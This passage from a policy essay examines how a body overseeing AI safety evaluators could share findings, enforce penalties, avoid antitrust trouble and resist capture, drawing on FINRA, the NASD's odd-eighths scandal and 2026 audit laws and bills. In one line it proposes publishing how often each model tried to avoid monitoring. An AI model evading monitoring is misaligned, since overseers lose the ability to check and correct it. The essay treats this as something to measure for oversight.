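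A mixed body should also never give developers' representatives one another's unpublished reports, even when they sit on the committee that revises the tests. Evaluators can tell that committee that a test failed to detect a certain kind of behaviour without naming the company or describing how it trained the model. If the body has only three or four developers, members may still guess which company it was, so staff should combine several findings before passing them on.

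Strict separation would also prevent evaluators from comparing developers, which is one of the main reasons to have outside evaluators. The body could show a small group every team's results in a standard form, such as how often each model tried to avoid monitoring, without revealing the developers' methods. That group could then publish the comparison.

Customers and the public still have to trust conclusions that they can't check. Secrecy about grades caused less trouble in nuclear power, because a regulator could inspect the plants for itself. Where AI has no such regulator, the body should appoint a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, to read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with the first. Redactions should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, unless the developer can show that a passage is still dangerous or valuable. Evidence that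 old would do little to help a hospital choose a model, but researchers could use it to find out which evaluators had been right.

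## Enforcing the rules under outside supervision

Even if an evaluator sees everything it needs and publishes everything it finds, the developer may not change its behaviour. Somebody then has to decide whether the developer broke a rule and what penalty it should face. If developers judge one another, the accused will suspect its competitors of using the rules against it, often with reason.

### From finding to penalty

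A workable procedure could run as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the finding to the body and the developer | Evaluator | Day 0 |
| Give written notice of the rule, the evidence and the possible penalty | The body's staff | 5 days |
| Fix the problem or dispute the finding | Developer | 30 days |
| Hold a hearing and decide, with reasons | Three people with no ties to any developer or to the evaluator | 45 days |
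| Publish the decision and the penalty | The body's staff | Same day |
| Appeal | Public supervisor, or an outside arbitrator if there is none | 14 days to file, 60 to decide |

A fully contested case would take 154 days, or about five months. By then the developer may have replaced the model. The penalty should therefore fall on the company, and any order to fix a safeguard should cover later models that use that safeguard.

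When a finding is urgent, such as that a model is helping people to break into hospitals, the panel's chair should be able to suspend the body's approval the same day and hold a hearing within two weeks. An appeal should normally postpone a fine, because the body would otherwise spend time and lose goodwill collecting money it might have to refund. An appeal shouldn't postpone a safety warning, but the warning should mention the appeal.

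A developer that fixes a minor problem within the 30 days should face no penalty, but the body should still publish what happened. Otherwise the developer could skip a test with every new model and run it only if someone noticed, without facing any consequences.

### What a member loses by leaving

A developer that can resign from a voluntary body will pay a penalty only if resigning would cost more. Suppose membership is worth *M* to the developer, and it has paid a deposit *B* that it forfeits if it leaves with a penalty unpaid. The largest penalty the body can enforce is *M* + *B*. If the body detects violations with probability *p*, it can deter one that saves the developer *s* only if *p*(*M* + *B*) > *s*.

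For example, if skipping some tests saves a developer £6 million and the chance of being caught is 40 per cent, the penalty has to exceed £15 million to deter it. A developer whose membership brings in £9 million of business would rather resign than pay that. A deposit of a little over £6 million would make up the difference, but it might also put the developer off joining. The body could start with a small deposit and raise it as customers come to rely on its approval.

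The body has few valuable things of its own to take away from a developer that breaks the rules: its mark of approval, committee seats, votes and shared testing tools. It could also stop sending the developer reports of other members' safety incidents, but that would be a mistake, because the developer might then miss a weakness that its own models share. If the body expels the developer, it loses access to the models of a company that has just shown it needs watching.

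Most of *M* therefore depends on people outside the body, such as a government that buys only approved models. Browser makers give web certificate rules their force in the same way. Without such customers, a voluntary body should rely mainly on publishing its findings. Its membership contract should also keep a departing member liable for earlier violations, and the body should announce when a member leaves with a case open.

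### How FINRA works

In finance, the law largely prevents firms from avoiding enforcement by resigning their membership. Nearly every US brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, the regulator Hassabis took as a model, so a firm that resigns gives up that business. FINRA can also bring a case against a firm for up to two years after it leaves.

More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA and pay it fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA keeps its income from fines apart from its ordinary budget, so its managers don't have to find violations to pay salaries. Public governors outnumber industry governors on its board. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms one and large firms three, which prevents the largest brokerages from taking every industry seat.

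FINRA's enforcement staff investigate a firm and usually tell it what charges they are considering. An office separate from enforcement has to approve the complaint. Most cases end in a settlement. If the firm contests the charges, a professional hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry hear the case. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, where most members come from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can reduce or cancel FINRA's penalty but can't increase it.

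The SEC also publishes most of FINRA's proposed rule changes for comment, decides whether to approve them, and can rewrite a rule itself. It inspects FINRA and can remove FINRA officers for serious failures. Every three years the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

This supervision hasn't satisfied FINRA's critics. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who thinks the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in disputes with brokers, but it based its list on public records of complaints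 and violations, so others can check it.

### How dealers captured FINRA's predecessor

FINRA dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. In the early 1990s the NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it.

A Nasdaq dealer quoted one price for buying a share and a higher price for selling it. The difference, called the spread, was the dealer's income. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition should often have pushed the spread down to one eighth, or 12.5 cents.

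William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). They found that for 70 of the shares, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). Without odd eighths, the spread could not fall below 25 cents, so someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250 to the spread, when it could have been $125. Dealers in similar shares on the New York and American exchanges used all the eighths.

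Differences in trading volume and other ordinary causes of wide spreads did not explain the pattern. Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were colluding implicitly, which the prices alone could not prove. The dealers' reaction to the publicity was stronger evidence. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994, and on the 27th dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began to use odd eighths. Average spreads fell by nearly half, which a sudden drop in the dealers' costs is unlikely to explain. In a second paper, Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that virtually all the dealers in Microsoft and Apple had switched together.

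In its own report, published in August 1996, the SEC concluded that the dealers had followed a pricing convention and harassed colleagues who broke it, and that the NASD had failed to act on signs of this. Peer pressure, which helped to make nuclear plants safer, enforced a bad rule in this case. A captured body may still be quite strict with people its members dislike. The SEC also found that dealers had pushed the NASD to act vigorously against traders who used an automated system for small orders, because those traders were costing them money.

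The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. The NASD also had to fill at least half of each governing board with people from outside the industry and use professional hearing officers. It had already moved regulation into a separate subsidiary, and it later sold Nasdaq. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. From January 1997, new SEC rules let the public's orders compete directly with dealers' quotes, and spreads fell by a further 30 per cent or so.

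The NASD could question dealers and demand their records, but two professors exposed the problem using price data. An AI evaluation body should make similar discoveries possible by publishing each test's results in a standard format. Researchers could then check, for instance, whether one evaluator's scores cluster just on the safe side of the threshold, as pollution readings did in Gujarat.

### Alpine Securities and the limits of private power

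If the law forces firms to obey a private body, the government has to keep enough control of that body. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, has tested how much control is enough. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unreasonable fees, including a monthly account fee of $5,000. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told the firm to stop those practices while it appealed. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of disobeying the order to stop and began a faster procedure, under which an expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

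In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. The court thought Alpine was likely to win its argument that a private organisation can't put a firm out of business on its own, because SEC review might come too late to save the firm. But it let FINRA continue its case, and it did not rule that FINRA as a whole is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

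That same month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency made the final decisions. The two cases support the same design for AI. If the law requires developers to belong to a body, or evaluators to have its approval, the body can investigate and recommend a penalty, but a public official should be able to review any exclusion before it takes effect. The official could also be allowed to order a short suspension in an emergency.

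### When a shared standard becomes a boycott

The constitutional limit in Alpine's case applies to bodies that exercise government power, so it probably wouldn't apply to a purely voluntary association. But such an association would be more exposed to antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a technical standard's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn a few practices, such as price-fixing, without much inquiry. A company that wins an antitrust claim normally recovers three times what it lost.

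*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) shows how a safety test can become the basis for a boycott. The American Gas Association twice refused its seal of approval to a gas burner made by Radiant, a small company. Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced the decision, and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct, if true, would be illegal.

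Computing power plays a similar role for AI. An evaluation body can publish a test and list the models that passed. If the large cloud providers then agreed among themselves not to host any model missing from the list, their agreement would look much like the utilities' refusal to supply gas. It would be even harder to defend because some of those providers sell models of their own. Each provider can adopt the same policy independently, for its own reasons, at much lower legal risk.

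A state's endorsement doesn't automatically protect such a body from federal antitrust law. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which told non-dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by competitors is immune only if the state actively supervises it.

A body that gives notice, reasons and an appeal is also in a better position to defend an exclusion in court. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut the private telephone lines of a Texas dealer without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate its members did not excuse this.

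Open-weight developers are the most likely to bring a case of this kind. A standard might require developers to be able to switch off a dangerous ability within 24 hours of its discovery, which open-weight developers can't do once people have downloaded the weights. The body should specify the level of safety it wants and let developers use different methods to show that they meet it. An open-weight developer might, for example, remove material on dangerous viruses from its training data and show that outsiders can't cheaply retrain the model to restore the ability.

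Some open models may still fail because they are more dangerous. The body would then have a good defence if it had published its evidence, applied the same threshold to its founders and kept the developer's competitors out of the decision.

### Agreements to slow down

An agreement among developers to delay their models would carry more antitrust risk than a shared test, because it restricts what customers can buy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous and said that argument should be made to Congress. Developers who agreed to pause for six months because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

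Competitors can also use a joint standard to keep safety low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a technical agreement with Daimler about exhaust-cleaning systems in diesel cars. The three had agreed on tank sizes for the cleaning fluid and had told one another that none would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An AI body's standard should be a minimum, with no understanding among members that they won't exceed it.

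The following table gives a rough idea of the risk under US law. The details of each case would matter a great deal.

| Conduct | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Publishing a test that anyone may use | Low |
| One developer delays its own model without consulting competitors | Low |
| Members must pass a safety test before release, under rules open to all | Moderate |
| Cloud providers agree to refuse models without approval | High |
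| Competing developers agree on a release date or a pause | High |

Making a release depend on a safety test is easier to defend than a fixed pause because developers can still compete to release sooner by doing better safety work. Independent people should set the threshold for passing, and developers should not tell one another their planned release dates.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards organisations limited protection in antitrust cases. Courts must weigh the benefits of an organisation's work as well as the harms. If the organisation notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss. The protection covers writing a standard and using it to assess products, but not price-fixing or dividing up markets.

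To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. A body run by three developers would have trouble meeting these conditions. The Act protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part, so a developer whose staff manipulate a committee can still owe triple damages.

The Act does little to protect private talks held before such an organisation exists. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Such talks are common and often lawful, but the participants would still be wise to bring in lawyers, keep minutes and leave release plans off the agenda.

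Companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop a competitor or a state from suing. Congress could give firmer protection by letting a public supervisor order or approve a slowdown. Courts, including the Supreme Court in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), have held that securities law overrides antitrust law in some areas that the SEC actively regulates. Developers that want the option of a joint pause therefore have a practical reason to want a public supervisor.

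### Legal backing for AI audits at the end of 2026

The United States has no federal law requiring audits of frontier models. Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its AI safety law will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits start in January 2028.

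The auditor can see unredacted material but mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer with a weak framework can therefore pass. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.015 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

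New York first passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

#### California

California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September, with OpenAI's support and over the objections of the software industry's trade association, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

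The first law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create, by January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. Developers may pay these organisations at market rates but may not tie the payment to the result. Grounds for suspending an organisation include misleading statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

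The agency must also convene small working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups only advise, and the state makes the decisions. This division of work is sensible and reduces the antitrust risk.

The second law, AB 1405, applies to a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law will have to be on a public register. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Accountants are exempt from some of the requirements, and the state accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

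Under an early draft of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private organisation had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

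California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in place for longer. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for outside evaluation. The new laws are a start, but for more than a year there may be no designated organisations to hire.

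#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. A discussion draft in June would have let the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license evaluators, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives that power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

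Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those that spend at least $10 billion and have more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to retain a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a licensed evaluator to report at least every six months. The evaluator would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it. If models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence, unless the evaluator showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the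 developer then failed to make.

This gives evaluators a strong reason to report bad news. It may also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. The Under Secretary could discourage this by asking evaluators to rank their findings.

The bill's standard for passing a model is less convincing. It would accept a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. On a purely financial reading, a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million, so it would pass if it brought benefits of $200 million. The developer and its customers might get most of the benefits while other people bore the risk. Evaluators also know much more about dangerous capabilities than about a model's economic value.

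Under the proposal described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, then a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then court review. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The GAO would report every year on whether evaluators remained independent of the AI industry.

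The bill has two weaknesses. Developers would still choose and hire their own evaluators. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, also criticises how little the bill does to establish the office that would supervise them. The bill creates the position of Under Secretary in its list of definitions. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

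#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico published in October and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers from time to time. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

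The bill criticised in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, would not require evaluators to hold a licence. Hashim objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The evidence from Gujarat suggests that Bullock is right.

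To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluator. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, since the government froze its best models in June without established rules. But the FRONTIER Act uses short time limits and a quick hearing to protect developers from a mistaken order, and it would keep a dangerous model out of use until the hearing was over. For a risk that could kill more than 50 people, this is better than Anthropic's draft, under which the model could stay in use during the legal dispute.

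Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

| Law or proposal | Who approves evaluators | Who supervises them | Must developers use one? |
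|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | No approval scheme described | No dedicated supervisor described | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | The same agency | No |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Auditors register with the agency | The agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary, with a yearly GAO report on independence | Yes, for the largest developers |
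| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | Evaluators certify themselves | They register with Commerce, which can't set standards for them | Yes |

Both federal proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, probably including Illinois's audit requirement. If Congress passed Anthropic's draft unchanged, the first compulsory state audits might never take place, and assessments by unlicensed evaluators would replace them.

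### Signs of capture

A supervisor can't attend every meeting, so it needs figures that show when something may be wrong. Each has possible innocent explanations.

| Sign | What to record | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High pass rates | Passes and failures for each auditor | The auditor examines safer models |
| Weakened rules | Every change after public comment, and who asked for it | The first version was unworkable |
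| Disputed findings | How many findings staff drop or soften after a developer objects | The evaluator made mistakes |
| Departures | Staff who leave for developers, and evaluators that stop working | Better pay, or too little work |
| Dissents | Objections from members who lose a vote, and whether events prove them right | Members really do agree |
| Uneven enforcement | Cases and penalties for founders, other members and competitors | Some firms break more rules |

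Pass rates are easy to misread because AI evaluators do so few assessments. Suppose 80 per cent of assessments end in a pass. An auditor would then pass five models out of five about a third of the time by chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and 20 out of 20 about 1 per cent of the time. But if ten honest auditors each do 20 assessments, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one of them will pass every model. When an auditor has such a record, the supervisor should have someone repeat its tests rather than punish it.

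Changes to the rules are easier to track because the drafts survive. An early version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, though it also bans relationships that would impair their independence. Amendments to SB 813 on 24 August removed its planned standards commission and the state's duty to write minimum safety standards, and the Business Software Alliance welcomed both changes. Neither episode proves capture, since lobbying is legal and some critics thought the original rules were premature. A supervisor should worry if nearly every change over several years goes in the same direction.

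Staff moves need similar care. *Trust but Verify* disclosed that, by the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Some movement is inevitable in a field this small, so it is more useful to ask whether people who go to developers had been unusually lenient with them beforehand.

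A complete lack of dissent can be a bad sign. If evaluators on a committee never object over two years, they may agree with the developers, or they may be afraid of losing work. The supervisor can find out which by interviewing them privately, including those who have left.

The NASD's record shows why uneven enforcement belongs on the list. A supervisor that looked only at the number of cases might have thought the NASD was doing well, even though the NASD spent much of its effort pursuing traders the dealers disliked. An AI body that mostly penalises open-weight developers and small startups would deserve suspicion too, unless repeated tests confirmed that their models were worse.

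The supervisor should publish these figures every year, with enough detail for outsiders to redo the calculations. If a body has no public supervisor, it should publish them itself and pay for an outside review by people its members didn't choose.
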